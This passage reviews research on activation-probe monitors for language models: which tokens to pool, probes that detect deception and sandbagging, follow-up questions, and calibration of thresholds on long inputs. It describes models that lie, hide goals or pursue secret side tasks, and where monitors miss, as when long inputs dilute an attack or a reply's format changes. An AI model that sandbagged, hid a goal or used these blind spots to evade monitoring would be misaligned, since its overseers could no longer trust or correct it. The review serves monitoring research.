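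| Property and scoring rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, last token | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.969 |
| Truthfulness, maximum over all tokens | 0.906 | 0.865 | 0.868 |
| Sentiment, last token | 0.983 | 0.968 | 0.982 |
| Sentiment, maximum over all tokens | 0.940 | 0.890 | 0.928 |

All six losses remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Such losses can arise if, for example, true answers average 1 at the last token and false ones average −1, but tokens in the middle of both average 2. The last token then separates the classes well, but the maximum nearly always comes from the middle, where the direction may not separate them at all.

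Sadeghi and Becker did not test directions fitted on all token positions, and they calculated their directions from averages and covariances rather than by logistic regression. They tried directions fitted on averaged activations and scored by the maximum, but these were never better than the last token. In the forum post's example of the same problem, the mean-pooled probe gave its highest score to the same word in the correct and the wrong version of an answer.

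A mismatch between how a probe is trained and how it is used doesn't always hurt performance. In that post, the probe trained on individual tokens classified whole statements better than the probe trained for that task. Obeso and colleagues' linear probe reached 0.864 on mathematics when each whole solution was scored by its highest-scoring token, although its training used only the maximum within short spans. Both probes had learned from labels on individual tokens, so their scores were somewhat informative before the end of the text.

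If the monitor has to use a different rule from the one used in training, such as a moving average instead of a window, the builder should score the same validation responses with both rules. Each rule needs its own threshold, and comparing the errors at those thresholds shows how much worse the monitor's rule performs. Long inputs can also create a mismatch between training and use, even when the rule stays the same.

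## Choosing tokens and pooling for deception

A factual error, such as a wrong date, usually has a specific position in the text, but a lie often doesn't, because the same words can be honest or a lie depending on what the model believes. A deception probe therefore depends heavily on which examples its training data contrasts, and the best tokens to read can change with the format of the reply.

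### Why a lie is hard to locate

*Telling FIBS* trains its probes to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements a model makes while believing they are false. This includes true statements that the model believes are false, but not honest mistakes. Some knowing falsehoods contradict something earlier in the conversation, such as a tool's output, so anyone with the transcript can find them. Others depend on a belief that the transcript doesn't show. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. A probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995, although their transcripts had the same structure.

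Some deception works by omission. If a model selling a used car describes it accurately but doesn't mention that the brakes failed, the reply contains no false statement for max pooling to pick out. Any evidence is in how the model represents its intention to deceive, and that evidence might be spread across the whole reply or appear only where the missing fact belonged.

A model's intention can also mislead a probe. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, told to protect the company's reputation even by omitting information. A customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, but a standard deception probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The team suspects that the probe may classify true statements as deceptive when the model's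 role calls for a lie.

An honest admission of an earlier lie causes a similar problem. Suppose a model gives an 80-token reply, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?", and the model responds in ten tokens. If tokens in a lie score 2 and tokens in an honest reply score −2, the four possible conversations get these scores:

| First reply | Answer to the question | Latest reply | Mean over both replies | Mean over latest reply |
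|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | Honest | −2 | −2 |
| Honest | No | Lie | −1.56 | 2 |
| Lie | No | Honest | 1.56 | −2 |
| Lie | Yes | Lie | 2 | 2 |

With a threshold of 0, averaging over both replies flags the admission and misses the new lie. This is correct if the label records whether most of the conversation was honest, but wrong if it records whether the latest reply was. A narrower mask removes the first reply's scores from the average, but attention still carries information about that reply into the second, so an admission may score higher than −2 in practice. *Telling FIBS* therefore includes all four kinds of conversation in its training data. Because "Yes" is honest in one row and a lie in another, a probe can't succeed by learning that one answer is always dishonest.

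### Last token, mean and attention

Bajwa and Poesio compared three pooling rules for deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B. The assistant replies in their training data were unfinished true statements, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", and only the system prompt indicated whether the assistant was honest or deceptive. They tested the probes on held-out statements and on two other datasets.

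AI Liar has 27 scenarios, each with one honest and one deceptive version. The assistant's answer is identical in both, and only the system prompt determines whether it is true. Roleplaying has 371 scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie, and the honest and deceptive replies differ in wording. The table gives AUROCs for logistic regression and for the simpler method that subtracts one class's average activation from the other's.

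| Test data | Logistic, last token | Logistic, mean | Logistic, attention | Difference of averages, last token | Difference of averages, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out statements | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| AI Liar | 0.818 | 0.974 | 0.989 | 0.959 | 0.992 |
| Roleplaying | 0.554 | 0.706 | 0.657 | 0.669 | 0.654 |

The held-out statements are too easy to help a builder choose. On Roleplaying, averaging raised AUROC by 0.15 when Bajwa and Poesio fitted the direction with logistic regression, but made no clear difference with their other method. Attention's small advantage over the mean also disappeared once the replies no longer resembled the training data.

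The set-up favours averaging in two ways. Bajwa and Poesio chose the layer by testing mean-pooled activations, and it may not be the best layer for the last token. The last-token probe was also trained on words in the middle of a sentence but scored the ends of complete replies, and this kind of mismatch lowers performance in other experiments.

None of these probes would work as a monitor on Roleplaying, where the best one caught 7.8% of the lies at a 1% false positive rate. Bajwa and Poesio note that a probe by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reached an AUROC of 0.964 on the same dataset with the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. They suggest that model size explains why their own probes did worse. The gap is larger than any difference they found between pooling rules.

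Bajwa and Poesio also tested probes for sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false claim, and the last token did best. In their arithmetic test, the replies had the form "I think 18 − 12 = 5", so an honest and a sycophantic reply differed only in the final number. With the difference of averages, the last token had an AUROC of 0.879 and the mean 0.802. Attention pooling reached 0.861, and in one example it put 38% of its weight on the answer. They did not check how well the probes separate false agreement from agreement with a user who is right, so part of the score may come from detecting that the reply repeats the user's claim.

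*Caught in the Act* (Boxo et al., 2025) also supports using the last token. Its probes distinguished models' arguments for wrong answers from arguments for correct ones, and used only the final position because combining positions lowered performance, though the paper gives no figures for that comparison. This doesn't contradict the Roleplaying result, because an argument for a wrong answer is a different kind of deception from a character's excuse.

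### One template, opposite effects

In an experiment described in a September 2026 forum post, changing the format of the replies helped one pooling rule and hurt the other. The experimenter trained probes on 287 role-playing replies and tested them on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately gives wrong answers to appear less capable. Earlier probes of this kind, which averaged over the whole response, had ranked sandbagging below honest answers on all five models tested, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273.

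One possible cause was format. The role-playing replies were free-form dialogue, while the sandbagging replies contained reasoning, tags and a multiple-choice answer. The experimenter therefore took 912 honest and sandbagging responses and made a second version of each that contained only the words "After considering the question, my answer is" followed by the original answer.

The experimenter then compared averaging over the whole response with averaging over its last four tokens, training a separate probe for each. After choosing the four-token window on Llama-3.1-8B, the experimenter fixed the procedure and ran it on Llama-3.2-3B, with these AUROCs:

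| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.350 to 0.448. The experimenter later found that the code had split some training replies incorrectly. Correcting this changed the difference to 0.395.

An AUROC of 0.221 means the probe usually scored honest responses above sandbagging ones. Reversing the scores would give 0.779, but the builder would need labelled sandbagging data to know to reverse them, and the reversed probe would then fail on role-playing. The experiment shows that a change of format can make one rule look better and the other worse. It doesn't show that either rule is good for detecting sandbagging, because three of the four results are below 0.5 and the fourth is only slightly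 above it.

The cause is unclear because the template removed the reasoning, shortened the reply and moved the answer close to the end, all at once. The last four tokens may therefore contain different parts of the reply in the original and the template. Removing the reasoning also removed the text that had justified the sandbagging label, so the new sentence may not express deception at all. Training a separate probe for each rule was sensible, but it means the results combine the effect of the tokens with that of the fitted direction.

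The topic of the question is another possible explanation. Nearly all the deceptive examples came from WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, and nearly all the honest ones came from MMLU, which covers general knowledge. Classifying examples only by which set the question came from gave an AUROC of 0.946. The opposite changes also appeared within each set, but the groups were very uneven, with only 21 deceptive MMLU examples and 29 honest WMDP ones.

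The experiment has not been peer reviewed, and its final test covered one small model from the same family as the model used to choose the window. In the early tests on Gemma-2-9B, the template hardly changed the result for whole-response averaging. The confidence interval treats the trained probes as fixed, so it doesn't include the variation that new training data would cause. But a builder can easily repeat the check by rewriting some test replies in another format and scoring both versions with each candidate rule.

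### How much variation comes from token selection

Natarajan and colleagues tried to measure which choices matter most. They trained 2,000 linear probes for deception on Gemma-2-9B, using true statements with an honest or a deceptive system prompt, much as Bajwa and Poesio did. They varied the wording of the system prompts, the facts, the layer and the tokens. They used analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation in AUROC came from each choice.

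| Choice | Share of variance, Gemma-2-9B | Share of variance, Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts used in training | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Token selection | 0.6% | 0.3% |

A share is roughly the variance of the options' average results divided by the variance of all the results. If the AUROCs had a standard deviation of 0.1, the averages for the system prompts would have a standard deviation of about 0.084, and the averages for the token selections about 0.008.

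The 0.6% covers only the five token selections the team compared, so it doesn't show how much pooling matters in general. Those selections were the first five response tokens, the first ten, all but the last five, all but the last ten, and the chat-template tokens. The sweep did not include last-token, max or attention pooling. The training replies were also short statements, in which several of these selections overlap. The prompts varied much more, with dozens of pairs describing white lies, concealment, forgery and other behaviours, so they would be expected to explain more of the variance.

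A small average effect can also hide large effects in particular cases. If a rule raised AUROC by 0.1 in half of the settings and lowered it by 0.1 in the other half, its own share of the variation would be zero, and the variation would be counted under interactions or left unexplained. On Gemma, 23.6% of the variation was unexplained. The comparison also used 150 validation examples from three datasets, none of which covered sandbagging.

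The breakdown is still a good reason to work on the training contrast before refining the mask. With the default prompts, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.689 across ten datasets. Choosing the best prompt pair for each dataset raised this to 0.797, but that figure is optimistic because the team chose the pairs using the test results. For sandbagging, a pair about concealment raised AUROC from 0.518 to 0.657. In a fairer test on synthetic data, where the type of deception was known in advance, the probe for that type beat the default in 12 of 16 cases.

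Whether the mask includes the end of each statement matters for this kind of training. Natarajan and colleagues excluded the last five tokens of each statement for their later probes, so that the probes would learn from the instruction to be honest or deceptive rather than from whether the completed fact was true.

### Asking a follow-up question

A monitor can also add text to create a position to probe. After the model replies, the monitor appends a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and a prewritten answer, both hidden from the user. It then runs the model over the new text and probes the end of the answer. This gives every conversation a comparable final position, regardless of the reply's length, and the question encourages the model to combine information about its honesty at that position.

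Processing the extra text takes little compute because the system can reuse its stored computation for the conversation so far. But the monitor can only run once the reply, or one step of an agent's work, is complete. It also has to process the question twice if it compares the scores after "Yes." and "No.", as *Telling FIBS* does.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested a simpler version in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They asked "Was your last response deceptive?", filled in "No" as the answer and trained a probe on the final token. They also trained an ordinary probe on individual response tokens and used it to score the average activation of each test response. The table gives AUROCs for probes about two-thirds of the way through the layers of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. For the last column, they trained a new follow-up probe on half of each test dataset and tested it on the other half.

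| What the model may lie about | Mean over response | Follow-up question | Follow-up, trained on same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its identity, in a game | 0.84 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Whether it has hazardous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The last column shows that the follow-up position contained information that separated the classes in each dataset, but the probe trained on other data did not learn a direction that used it. Natarajan and colleagues saw the same gap. Their probes trained and tested within one dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of their ten datasets. However, such a probe can also learn the dataset's topic or wording, so these scores don't prove that it detects lying.

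"Sparsity" in the paper's title refers to sparse autoencoders, not to lies confined to a few tokens. These networks rewrite an activation as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. On Gemma-2-27B, logistic probes on these features had AUROCs between 0.31 and 0.67, compared with 0.35 to 0.67 on the original activations. The paper therefore offers no evidence about which pooling rule best detects a single false phrase in a long, otherwise honest reply.

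Moustafa and colleagues also trained probes separately on fabrications, exaggerations and omissions. No type was best throughout. Training on omissions gave the highest average at a shallow layer, mainly because of one dataset. Training on a mixture of all three was never best. They did not run significance tests, so small differences between types mean little.

*Telling FIBS* got much better results from follow-up questions than *Beyond Liars' Bench*, probably in part because it trained on 153,000 conversations from 28 sources rather than 1,000 examples from the supplementary dataset. Its results were still improving when it used all of its data. It compared two kinds of probe that read only the last token before the end-of-turn marker with two that read all the tokens of the follow-up question and its answer. Of the probes that read all the tokens, one uses covariance pooling and the other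 is a small transformer that attends across both tokens and layers.

The study tested the four probes on SHADE-Arena, where an agent may secretly pursue a second task while doing the one the user asked for. On most of the larger models, all four had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other. But on Kimi K3, the two that read every token reached 0.98, while the last-token probes reached 0.89 and 0.94. The every-token probes also did consistently better at detecting when a hint had made a model abandon an answer it believed. These results support reading more than one token, but the better probes also combined layers in more complex ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling.

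The wording of the question mattered most on the smallest models. Across three questions, AUROC varied by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5-2B, but by no more than 0.06 on Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters. Long agent tasks produced false positives unless the question was specific, so for those tasks the researchers asked about a "hidden side task".

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that three detectors worked well when a prompt told a model to lie, but did much worse on models trained to hide a behaviour and deny it. The team trained 13 versions of two Qwen models this way and checked in their written reasoning that they knew about the behaviour. The detectors, which did not read this reasoning, had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on the prompted lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of lies and honest replies that a detector classifies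 correctly, so 0.5 is chance. On the trained models, a probe trained on conversations with a follow-up question reached 0.65, and the other two detectors reached 0.52 and 0.50. A language model that read the reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the team had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie.

*Telling FIBS* later tested seven of the same models and one of its own. Its AUROCs were at least 0.90 on five of the eight, about 0.82 on two and 0.63 on the last. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Cooney and colleagues, because AUROC doesn't require a threshold and the later study kept only lies that were clear from the model's reasoning. The model that scored 0.63 had learned to do badly at mathematics in English. Once the conversation contained an example of this behaviour, AUROC rose to 0.93. This suggests that the model may not have believed it had a hidden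 goal until then, in which case no choice of tokens would have let a probe detect that belief earlier.

A simpler method, worth trying first, is to ask the follow-up question and compare the probabilities that the model gives to "Yes" and "No", without a probe. On the eight models with hidden goals, this method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the transformer probe.

### Checking whether the probe relies on wording

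Deceptive replies often differ from honest ones in vocabulary, length or tone, and a probe can learn these differences instead of deception. Boxo and colleagues found that probes relied on textual clues and did significantly worse once the researchers filtered those clues out.

A text-only classifier measures how well a probe could do from wording alone. It uses the same examples, labels and data splits as the probe, but its inputs are words or short word sequences instead of activations. If its AUROC is 0.90 and the probe's is 0.91, there is little evidence that the probe uses anything beyond wording. The layer-0 check serves a similar purpose for single words.

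The control needs two versions because activations can carry information from outside the mask. The first uses only the text inside the mask. On AI Liar, it would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, since every answer appears once as honest and once as deceptive. The second uses everything the model had processed by that point, including the system prompt. One AI Liar scenario mentions a reward only in its deceptive version, where the assistant "really need[s] to get a high reward". A probe on the identical answers could detect this incentive through attention and score well without representing the lie. To rule this out, a builder can write scenarios in which the assistant has the same incentive but the answer is true.

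A classifier based on word counts is a weak control when detecting the lie requires reasoning, so the builder should also have a language model judge the transcript. The choice of judge affects how good the probe looks by comparison. In *Caught in the Act*, GPT-4o was roughly 10 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o-mini. On SHADE-Arena, the best probe in *Telling FIBS* had an AUROC of 0.987 and the strongest text monitor 0.977, so most of the evidence was available in the transcript. The gap was wider at a 1% false positive rate. On the largest Qwen model, the covariance probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the secret task began than a Kimi K3 monitor did. *Telling FIBS* set these thresholds on the test data, so both detection rates may be somewhat optimistic.

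A probe can still be useful when a text monitor performs well. If an agent's report contradicts a tool's output, a language model can identify the lie by reasoning, but a probe may detect the same contradiction with much less compute. For lies that depend on a hidden belief, the control should be close to chance. If it isn't, the honest and deceptive examples differ in some visible way, and the builder should fix the dataset before comparing pooling rules.

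## Setting the threshold and testing it on long inputs

Even a probe that detects more than wording needs a threshold, and the builder often sets it on inputs much shorter than some the monitor will receive. Kramár and colleagues measured what can go wrong with Gemini probes that detect requests for help with cyber attacks. They trained the probes on short prompts, then tested them on inputs of up to about a million tokens.

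### How the Gemini study worked

The training set contained 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short samples of ordinary traffic and 41 multi-turn attacks. For each method, the team trained 100 probes with different random seeds, kept the one with the lowest error on a separate set of short inputs, and used that same set to choose the threshold.

That error was the weighted measure described earlier, averaged over several datasets. It weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic by 50, missed attacks by 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions by 2.

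The team made long harmless inputs by adding whole code repositories before or after coding requests from ordinary traffic. These inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For long attacks, the team placed a harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository.

| Method | Short attacks missed | False alarms, short traffic | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long traffic |
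|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 1.05% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 0.3% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 11.37% | 1.01% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Trained with attention, scored by MultiMax | 8.35% | 1.88% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Windowed attention | 8.58% | 0.7% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention trained on long inputs | 9.40% | 0.6% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

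On short inputs, all six methods missed between 8 and 14% of attacks and flagged less than 2% of ordinary traffic. A builder who tested only on short inputs would not have seen how the methods differed on long ones.

### Why each method succeeded or failed

Dilution explains the result for the mean. If an attack takes up 100 of 900,000 tokens and those tokens score 5 above the background, it raises the mean score by only 0.0006. The probe flagged 0.87% of long attacks and 0.5% of long harmless inputs, so it barely distinguished them at this length.

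Attention has a similar problem because its weights have to add up to 1. For 20 attack tokens to get half the total weight, their pre-softmax scores must be 2.2 higher than those of the other tokens in a 200-token prompt, and 10.7 higher in a 900,000-token one. A probe can do well on short training prompts without learning such a large gap.

The moving average gives little or no weight to distant text, so a long input can't dilute an attack. But a longer input also gives the maximum of that average more chances to cross the threshold. The false positive rate rose from 1.01% on the short prompts to 13.55% at 900,000 tokens. If those chances were independent, it would have reached about 60%, even if the short prompts had been 10,000 tokens long. The smaller increase suggests that high scores cluster in certain inputs, although repository code may also trigger this probe less often than the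 requests do.

The probe scored with MultiMax was trained with ordinary attention. During that training, a high value score on a harmless token had little effect if the token's attention weight was low. MultiMax drops the attention weights, so any such token can cause a false alarm, and a million-token input may contain many. A probe both trained and scored with MultiMax flagged 7.76% of long ordinary traffic and missed 0.4% of long attacks. Using MultiMax for both steps did not reliably prevent false alarms, however, since a probe with 20 heads flagged 82.14% of long ordinary traffic.

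Windowed attention compares each token only with its neighbours in a ten-token window, so the rest of the input can't dilute an attack's score. An isolated high score also counts for less unless that token's learned weight is high too. The false alarm rate still rose from 0.7% to 1.23%.

Training an ordinary attention probe on long inputs also solved the problem, by showing it examples of code it should ignore. This cost 22 times as much as training on short inputs, because the activations did not fit in the accelerators' memory and the team had to load them in parts.

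Small differences between the best rows mean little. The percentages for the first five methods match a test set of 231 long attacks, so the moving average missed four and windowed attention missed seven. Those in the last row don't match that count, which suggests that the team tested the long-trained probe on a slightly different set.

The table also compares methods at different false positive rates. A higher threshold would reduce the moving average's false positives but increase its misses. Before settling on a weight of 5 for a miss, the team used a weight of 1, which favours higher thresholds. With that weight, the moving average missed 4.76% of long attacks with a false positive rate of 4.19%, while windowed attention missed 9.96% with a false positive rate of 0.37%. On long inputs alone, the choice between them at those thresholds would depend on how many false positives the service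 can accept.

### Other tests favoured other methods

Kramár and colleagues found that no method did best on every test. The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to do the same classification.

| Test | Moving-average maximum | Windowed attention | Attention trained on long inputs | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 16.78% | 6.71% | 7.04% | 14.09% |
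| False alarms, harmless multi-turn security conversations | 75.41% | 11.48% | 4.92% | 19.67% |
| Misses, multi-turn attacks | 5.41% | 26.25% | 29.34% | 13.51% |
| Misses, known jailbreaks | 2.95% | 2.41% | 3.33% | 8.74% |
| Misses, attacks rewritten as stories | 14.15% | 42.46% | 35.50% | 20.65% |

The moving average caught nearly 95% of multi-turn attacks but also flagged 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. It was probably responding mostly to the subject. A long discussion of security contains many passages that resemble part of an attack, and a single high average is enough to trigger an alarm. The training data had no dedicated set of harmless security conversations to correct this. Even with a weight of 1 for a miss, the probe flagged 67.21% of the harmless multi-turn conversations, so a threshold adjusted for length would not have fixed the problem.

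The study covers only cyber attacks, and its traffic and main model are private, so outsiders can't repeat it. The probes classified only inputs, not replies. All the long inputs were code, and the figures for harmless multi-turn conversations are consistent with a set of only 61 conversations. The best methods performed too similarly to rank. In resampled comparisons, windowed attention beat a design found by AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs automatically, 51% of the time. The error bars for probes reflect variation between random seeds but not the limited number of test examples, so the real uncertainty is larger.

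A service with a firm limit on input length may not need windowed attention. On public datasets with no shift in length between training and testing, ordinary attention had a median AUROC of 0.983 and windowed attention 0.979.

### Set a threshold for each length band

False positive rates can change with length in either direction. In Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, the subject is detectors of AI-written text, but their formula applies to any average of token scores. Suppose a threshold has false positive rate α at length n₀, and the average score of harmless text doesn't depend on length. At length n, the rate is approximately

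1 − Φ(z·√(n/n₀))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is the number of standard deviations between the average harmless score and the threshold at length n₀. For α = 1%, z is 2.33, and the false positive rate rises to 12.2% at length n₀/4 and falls to about two in a million at 4n₀. A single threshold on a mean is therefore too low for short inputs and higher than necessary for long ones, while a single threshold on a maximum has the opposite problem.

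The assumption about the average score often fails, so the builder should measure the false-alarm rate instead of calculating it. Janga and Zhan set thresholds for 5% false alarms on 200-token texts, then applied them to 10-token texts. The Binoculars detector flagged 29.4% of the human texts, but a detector based on average log-probability flagged only 1.0%, because its average score for human text falls as the text gets shorter.

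With a separate threshold for each length, the average false positive rate stayed between 4.9 and 5.1% for all three detectors at all six lengths. A single threshold for all lengths from 10 to 100 tokens was too coarse. With it, Binoculars flagged 10.6% of the shortest human texts and 1.4% of the longest.

To set the threshold in one band, the builder runs the monitor on m harmless inputs of that length and keeps the final pooled score of each. A new input with score S gets the value

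p = (1 + number of harmless inputs scoring at least S)/(m + 1)

and the monitor flags it if p is at most α. With 999 harmless inputs and α = 1%, the monitor raises an alarm when no more than nine of them score as high as the new one. This ranking doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it does assume that the new harmless inputs come from the same mix as the 999.

The mix of texts in a length band matters as much as their length. At 50 tokens, the log-probability detector's threshold flagged 13.2% of human texts from Wikipedia but only 0.8% from a news collection. A band that combines code, chat and legal documents can therefore have the right average false-alarm rate while nearly all the false alarms affect one group of users.

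When the monitor judges a reply during generation, the reply can pass through several bands, and each band adds a chance of a false alarm. If each of three bands allows 1% false alarms, a harmless reply that passes through all three can have up to a 3% chance of triggering one. The builder can divide the overall false-alarm limit among the bands, then check the total rate on complete harmless replies.

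In some bands, no threshold will catch enough attacks. Janga and Zhan withhold the verdict when the upper end of the detection rate's confidence interval is below a preset minimum. A monitor still has to handle those inputs, but it can send them to a different classifier.

### Insert a known signal into longer text

Real attacks in long inputs are scarce, so a builder usually has to make synthetic ones. An insertion test puts a known harmful request into harmless text and measures how often the monitor still catches it.

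*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026), a study of language models trained for moderation, is a good template for this test. It placed short harmful texts at five positions, from start to end, in Wikipedia text of 256 to 32,768 words. Across 15 moderation models and settings, the average share of harmful texts detected fell from 76.0% at the shortest length to 25.1% at the longest.

They then repeated the harmful text until it filled the whole input, which kept the length but removed the dilution. Detection fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%, so most of the original loss came from the harmless text around the signal, not from length. A probe builder could use the same control to decide whether to change the pooling rule or look for a problem in how the language model processes long inputs.

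The position of harmful text can matter too. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, asked three language models to list the harmful sentences in prompts of 600 to 6,000 tokens. The models found fewer of them as prompts grew longer, and generally did better on those near the beginning. Both studies tested models that answer in words, so a probe may show a different pattern.

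A test for a probe could run as follows:

1. Choose 200 short attacks and 200 harmless requests on similar subjects.
2. Insert each one at the start, middle and end of harmless text from real traffic. Use several lengths, up to the longest input the service accepts.
3. Keep a copy of each harmless text with nothing inserted.
4. Run the complete monitor, including its token mask and any truncation, with the threshold for each length.
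5. Report misses separately for each length and position, and false alarms on the texts with a harmless request and on those with nothing inserted.

The harmless requests test whether the insertion itself raises the score, since an abrupt change of subject might do so. The harmless text should also include passages that sound dangerous. Chen and colleagues removed any passage that one of their filtering models flagged, which helps keep the labels accurate but also removes the text most likely to cause false alarms.

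A request at the start of a long input has the same activations as it does alone, because causal attention prevents later text from changing them. If the mask leaves out template tokens, the maximum score can't be lower than it was for the short attack. So if the probe catches the request alone but misses it at the start of a long input, the cause must be a higher threshold for long inputs or a fault such as truncation. When the request is in the middle or at the end, the preceding text can change its activations and hide the signal.

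A mean-pooled probe should miss more as inputs get longer, at all three positions. If a last-token probe mainly misses content at the start of the input, it has probably lost the signal over the distance. The Gemini study's main results combine all three positions into one miss rate, so they can't show either pattern.

Running a model on million-token inputs takes a lot of compute, but the builder can test several pooling rules from one run. For a linear probe, the builder only has to save the token scores, then apply the mean, the maximum and each moving average to them. For an attention probe, the builder has to save two numbers per token for each head.

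### Compare rules on the same examples

When two pooling rules are tested on the same attacks, most of what makes an attack hard for one also makes it hard for the other. A paired comparison, which compares the rules attack by attack, therefore reduces the uncertainty in the difference between their results.

Suppose rule A catches 150 of 200 attacks and rule B catches 140. Treating these as separate samples gives a difference of 5 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 14. But if both rules catch the same 135 attacks, A alone catches 15 and B alone catches 5. Comparing the rules attack by attack narrows the interval to about 1 to 9 points, which is evidence that A is better.

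A paired bootstrap calculates this interval without a formula. The builder draws 200 attacks at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and computes the difference between the two rules on that draw. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. All versions of an attack, at different lengths and positions, have to stay together in each draw because they are not independent. If the builder also redraws the harmless calibration inputs and recalculates both thresholds each time, the interval includes the uncertainty in the thresholds.

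The comparison should use the false positive rate that the service can accept, because the result can depend on that rate. Gao tested whether adding activations to a monitor based on text features helped it recognise high-stakes inputs. With thresholds meant to give a 5% false positive rate, activations raised the detection rate by 26 percentage points, with an interval from 15 to 43. At 10%, the gain was 8 points, with an interval from −2 to 22, which includes zero.

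AUROC can fall while a monitor's performance at the chosen threshold improves. In an exploratory experiment, Gao trained a refusal-predicting monitor to do well at low false alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a threshold intended to give 10% false alarms, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and measured false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This is evidence that the two measures can disagree, but not that the training method works, because Gao had already looked at the test results and a similar attempt at 5% failed.

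### How many harmless examples are enough

Testing a low false positive rate takes a lot of harmless data. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in N independent examples is (1 − p)^N. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

If a probe raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless examples, the upper bound on its true false-alarm rate is about 0.1%. With 300 examples, the bound is 1%. In the Gemini study, the probe with ordinary attention raised no false alarms on 812 long harmless inputs, so its true rate could still be as high as 0.37%.

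Any false alarms raise the number needed:

| False alarms observed | 95% upper bound with 3,000 examples | Examples needed for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 4,700 |
| 3 | 0.26% | 7,800 |
| 5 | 0.35% | 10,500 |

Verifying the 0.1% limit that Cunningham and colleagues used for their comparisons takes at least 3,000 harmless conversations. Each length band that needs its own guarantee requires that many, so five bands require at least 15,000. If long inputs are too scarce for that, the builder should report the weaker bound that the available examples support instead of the average over all lengths.

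The examples have to be independent and counted in the unit that can trigger an alarm. Three thousand turns from 100 conversations are closer to 100 independent examples than to 3,000. Gao considers an agent that tries a harmless task ten times. If each attempt has a 5% false positive rate and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%.

By the same arithmetic, the builder needs at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − α) harmless calibration examples to be 95% confident that a threshold's false positive rate is at most α, even if the threshold is the highest score among them. That is 59 examples for α = 5% and 2,995 for α = 0.1%. One of Gao's experiments had only 23, too few even for α = 10%, so the monitor set no threshold and gave no verdicts.

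Having enough calibration data doesn't help if real inputs differ from it. Gao set thresholds for a tool-using agent on 100 harmless cases, with a confidence bound on the false-positive rate below 10%, but two of the monitors then flagged 18.7% and 20.0% of harmless test cases. Gao calculated that chance would produce a rate as high as 18.7% less than 0.2% of the time, so the test cases must have come from a different distribution than the calibration cases. A builder should therefore fix the threshold first, test it once on fresh examples from recent traffic, and repeat the test when the language model or its users change.

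### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

With a single threshold, the probe alone classifies every input, including those it can barely separate. With two thresholds, the monitor can accept inputs that score below the lower one, flag those that score above the upper one, and send the rest to a language-model classifier. McKenzie and colleagues describe their work as the first to combine activation probes with language-model monitors in this way.

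The probe adds very little computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on every layer takes about 377,000 operations per token. The model itself takes roughly 54 billion, at two operations per parameter. Nearly all the added computation therefore comes from processing the cases the probe passes on.

In the Gemini study, the lowest weighted error came from combining a windowed-attention probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash and passing about 8% of inputs on to Flash, although one passage of the paper gives the figure as 3%. Both classifiers had higher errors alone, at 2.04% for Flash and 2.64% for the probe. Passing on more inputs made the results worse because the two have different weaknesses. Flash caught more multi-turn attacks and more attacks rewritten as stories, while the probe caught more known jailbreaks and raised fewer false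 alarms on security questions.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because most of the error bars overlap and the team drew the cost curves by trying many thresholds on the test data. They did not consider the threshold search a problem, but it probably makes the best point look slightly too good. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than Flash at every cost, so a more expensive classifier is not always better.

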